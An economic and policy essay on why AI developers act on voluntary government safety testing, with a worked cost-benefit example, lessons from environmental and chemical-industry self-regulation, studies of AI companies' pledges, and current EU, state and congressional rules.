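The FCA has chosen an awkward compromise: it announces which firms are taking part but not how well their systems perform. A customer who hears that a bank is testing its AI with the regulator may assume that the regulator approves of it. NIST guards against this misunderstanding by requiring developers to state, whenever they use their results, that NIST doesn't endorse their product. The FCA could ask its firms to include a similar disclaimer with almost no effort.

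## Why a developer follows advice it is free to refuse

A developer usually follows nonbinding advice when the loss it expects to avoid for itself is greater than the cost of acting. The expected loss is the chance of something going wrong multiplied by the damage to the company from lost customers, lawsuits, government action or embarrassment. If the managers care about people outside the company, that concern counts as part of the loss. This rule leaves out a lot, such as quarrels between departments, but it explains why companies that readily fix jailbreaks seldom postpone a launch.

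### A one-day fix and a twelve-week delay

Suppose a company is about to release a model that should earn $50 million a week. (The figures in this example are invented.) Government testers report a jailbreak that helps users attack computer networks. The company thinks there is a 2% chance that someone will use the model in a serious attack during its first year. Such an attack would cost the company $1 billion.

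The developer's engineers can block the reported jailbreak in a day for $1 million, without delaying the launch. This would lower the chance of an attack to 1.5%. The testers also recommend rebuilding the safeguards so that similar jailbreaks fail, which would lower the chance to 0.5% but take twelve weeks and delay the launch. The developer would lose $600 million in sales and expects to recover half later from customers who wait, so the delay would cost it $300 million.

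An attack would also do $40 billion of damage to hospitals, banks and other victims, which the company wouldn't have to pay for.

| | One-day fix | Twelve-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of an attack | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| Loss the company expects to avoid for itself | $5 million | $10 million |
| Cost to the company | $1 million | $300 million |
| Loss avoided, including other people's | $205 million | $410 million |

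The company makes the fix because it is worth five times what it costs. The delay would prevent twice as much harm as the fix, but the company refuses it because it costs 30 times what it is worth to the company. Each week of waiting costs $25 million, so the company would wait less than three days for a benefit of $10 million.

If the company counted everyone's losses, the delay would look worthwhile, because those losses come to $410 million and the delay costs the company $300 million. Customers who have to wait for the model also lose something, and if their loss came to more than $110 million, the delay would be a mistake for society as well. But the company doesn't make this comparison, because it bears only one forty-first of the damage.

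The probabilities are the least reliable part of any such calculation. Nobody can measure a 1.5% chance of an attack that has never happened, and a company that wants to launch can easily persuade itself that the figure is lower. The cost of a delay is much harder to dismiss, because the sales department has already forecast the revenue.

### What changes the calculation

Technical advice works by correcting the developer's estimate of the risk. OpenAI had no reason to spend money on the flaws in ChatGPT Agent until CAISI showed that an attack using them worked about half the time. Testers can also lower the cost of fixing flaws, as AISI did by giving OpenAI detailed reports and attacking the repaired safeguards. Both effects favour fixes over delays. To justify a twelve-week delay on its own risk alone, the company in the example would have to learn that waiting would lower the chance of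 an attack by 30 percentage points.

A developer has more to lose by ignoring a finding if it is published, because customers and journalists can see that the company knew about it. But developers control much of what is published. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), that outside testers need its approval to publish pre-release results and that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards. It also said that some government findings stay private because the agencies prefer it.

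Customers can make a good result valuable to a company, as they did with FDA's letters and NIST's rankings. Government purchasing can do the same, as it did with C2 ratings. CAISI and AISI offer developers no such reward. An agency could refuse to buy models that haven't been tested, but this would mainly encourage companies to take the test. To encourage repairs, the agency would have to ask whether the company had fixed what the testers found.

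Legal liability makes the developer pay for some of the harm to others. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, over chatbots that allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves. If courts made the company in the example pay for a tenth of the $40 billion in harm to victims, the delay would be worth $40 million more to the company, enough to justify another 11 days. A written warning from a government agency would also help a victim prove that the company knew about the danger, which gives the company a reason to act on warnings but also to avoid receiving them in writing.

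A delay can cost a company much more if a competitor launches a similar model in the meantime. The company might then recover only a fifth of its lost sales instead of half, which would raise the cost of the twelve-week delay from $300 million to $480 million. If every company had to wait, most customers would still be there afterwards. This explains why companies attach conditions to their promises to stop. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached their danger limits, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

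Finally, the government may have the power to suspend a model launched against its advice. Suppose the company thinks that launching against officials' wishes carries a 30% chance of a suspension, which would cost it $250 million. The threat adds $75 million to its expected loss, enough to make it wait three weeks. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 for 13 days, soon after the Commerce Department's order had taken Anthropic's best models offline. In the example, the threat does far more than the technical finding to delay the launch, but the company is waiting for officials' permission, and the model may be no safer when they give it.

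### Bargaining under the threat of a law

Economists have studied a similar problem in pollution control, where companies sometimes agree to clean up when no law requires it. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator and a company negotiating, both knowing that a law may follow if they fail to agree.

In a hypothetical case, a law would make a factory remove 100 tons of pollution at a cost of $100 million, and the legislature has a 40% chance of passing it. Without an agreement, the factory can expect to pay $40 million and the regulator can expect 40 tons to be removed. The factory could remove pollution for less money if it chose its own methods, so it might offer to remove 45 tons at a cost of $35 million to itself, which would leave both sides better off. If the chance of a law rose to 80%, the regulator could expect 80 tons without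 an agreement and would have no reason to accept 45.

In the model with a single company, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists, but how much the company cleans up depends on how likely the law is. If the threat of the law is strong enough, the agreement can, but won't necessarily, lead to the level of cleanup that is best for society. An agreement is therefore not evidence that a company is doing enough, because when a law is unlikely, the company can comply with the agreement by doing very little.

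When several companies are involved, each would prefer the others to do the work that prevents the law. Segerson and Miceli found that this can make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that had to meet a joint target or face a tax on emissions. They found that some companies would still take part while others benefited without contributing. AI developers face the same temptation, since a company that never submits a model to CAISI also benefits if Congress decides voluntary testing is enough.

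Threatening legislation is a slow and clumsy way to deal with one uncooperative company. In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommended that regulators start with persuasion and, only if the company doesn't cooperate, escalate to warnings, fines, and finally suspending or revoking its licence. They drew these steps as a pyramid because they expected regulators to settle most cases at the bottom. The penalties at the top give companies a reason to cooperate early.

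A regulator also needs the middle of the pyramid, because if its only penalty is to shut a company down, it will rarely dare to use it over a moderate problem, and companies know this. The US government has this difficulty with frontier models. CAISI can give advice, and the Commerce Department can restrict a model so severely that its developer switches it off, but federal officials have few measures in between for a company that ignores a serious finding. OSHA, by contrast, can set a deadline, fine an employer that misses it and return to check.

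### The chemical industry's experience without penalties

The American chemical industry tried to improve its safety and environmental record without penalties. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, partly because of the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. In October 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes with more than 100 management practices, and required all its members to adopt it. The codes required companies to reduce pollution but didn't specify by how much. Members assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

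In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions reports that factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of these companies were members at any given time from 1990 on. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

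Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, possibly because they had more to gain from looking responsible. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The association could still have pointed to great progress, because the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period.

Members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies. That check depends on companies that joined or left during the period, though, and most members did neither. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care sped up its members' progress, but it doesn't prove that the programme slowed them down.

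King and Lenox contrast this with the nuclear power industry, whose own safety body has a much better reputation. That body twice chose to give its assessment of a plant to the federal nuclear regulator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the regulator's role may not be the only reason for the better reputation. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". CAISI and AISI are informed outsiders, but neither can impose penalties.

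### How well AI companies have kept their pledges

The best study of the 2023 White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from each of the 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

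Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Of the eight commitments, the companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this commitment. (The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%. The second figure can't be right, since the other five companies could have scored at most two-thirds each, which would make an average of 20.8%.)

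A company can score low because it kept quiet about its work, particularly on security, where silence may be sensible. A high score doesn't prove the pledge made a difference. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would have done that anyway to sell the models. As the decision rule would suggest, companies probably kept promises that already suited them more readily than expensive ones.

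In May 2024, 20 companies made a stronger promise at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish limits on acceptable risk and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk within those limits. Eighteen months later, eight of the 20 had not published the promised safety framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies did publish against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an unrealistic standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or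 "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. A company can keep such a promise whatever it does, and government testers can't easily use it to argue for a delay.

Companies can also change a promise before they have to keep it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford study of 12 revisions to these frameworks, found 306 significant changes to existing commitments. Of these, 75% weakened or removed a commitment or moved it to another document. But the companies also added 173 new commitments.

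Eight of the revisions came with some explanation from the company. The explanations left out 30% of the changes and mentioned another 34% too vaguely for a reader to learn what had changed. They omitted or only vaguely mentioned 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. The exact percentages are uncertain because language models did much of the coding and no other person checked it independently. Zhu also warns that the omissions don't prove an intention to hide anything.

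These studies measure documents and disclosures more than behaviour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks are still limited, and no standard audit exists. Nobody has yet measured what share of government advice developers follow.

### Binding rules in force

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models. A developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and to send any update within five business days. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall a model.

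The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the company in the example had annual sales of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, twice the cost of the twelve-week delay. But the AI Act doesn't require approval before release, so the Commission may find a problem only after people have started using the model.

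California has required large developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026. If they make a significant change to it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although it isn't clear what counts as a violation. A fine of that size would hardly affect a decision about a $300 million delay. It could also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate.

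Illinois has gone further with a law on audits. An audit can check whether a company kept its promises, which the public usually can't do from a published framework. This only works if the company promised something specific.

### Bills in Congress

The federal bills differ mainly in who would examine a model and whether anyone could stop its release. In 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing by the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill would cover any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and that developers who released one without complying would face steep daily fines.

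Representatives Obernolte and Trahan rely more on private auditors in their June 2026 draft. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor every six months to check that they were following their safety plans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so one violation lasting twelve weeks could cost $84 million. The requirements would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

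The two representatives introduced the safety provisions separately in July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Officials would then have a law written for this purpose, instead of relying on export controls as they did against Anthropic.

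Trahan's office said the bill would also override the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since been rewriting it to override only less strict state laws, but Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced on November 10, comes closest to making the present system compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day NSA review before release, which the government could extend by another 30 days. A company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway.

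That deadline protects developers from an indefinite wait, which Executive Order 14409 doesn't do. But an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by being late. If the NSA made a finding in time, the bill would no longer let the company accept the risk and launch anyway. The company would have to act on the finding or keep the model off the market.

None of these bills has become law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but they will lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by President Trump, whose June order ruled out using the voluntary framework for mandatory licensing. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support for frontier safety rules as bipartisan but their scope and timing as uncertain.

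### Whether voluntary testing delays a law

Critics worry that voluntary programmes make legislation less likely. Segerson and Miceli's model gives this worry some support, because in it a company accepts an agreement partly to avoid a law. The FDA's food consultations may be an example. Officials said in 2008 that the voluntary process was working so well that a compulsory rule might be unnecessary.

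There is less evidence that this has happened with AI. The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments intended to follow them until regulations on the same subjects came into force. More than three years later, Congress still hasn't passed any, but disagreements over state laws and fear of falling behind China would have slowed it down anyway. Voluntary testing didn't stop members of Congress from proposing compulsory testing in 2025 and again in 2026.

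The usual reply is that voluntary testing builds the skill a law would need. This is convincing for technical skill. If Congress had required government tests in early 2023, neither CAISI nor AISI would have existed to design them. The June 2026 draft would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise $100 million a year for it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times its present budget, and lawmakers would have had less reason to propose it if CAISI had never found anything. Gottheimer also argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

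But voluntary testing has done less to prepare officials to decide which results should stop a release. An adviser can report a jailbreak without saying how bad it is, whereas a regulator has to say whether the company may launch. In June, after nearly two years of testing under the voluntary agreements, Anthropic and the Commerce Department had not agreed on which results should prevent a launch. The government can also lose its technical skill. CAISI has lost directors and other staff, and a law passed in 2028 would be hard to carry out if the people who know how to test models had left by then.

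Congress could reduce the risk of delay by setting a date on which testing becomes compulsory unless lawmakers vote otherwise. CAISI and the developers would have until then to agree on what counts as a serious finding. If Segerson and Miceli are right, the deadline would also make developers take voluntary advice more seriously in the meantime, because ignoring it would probably lead to a binding rule.
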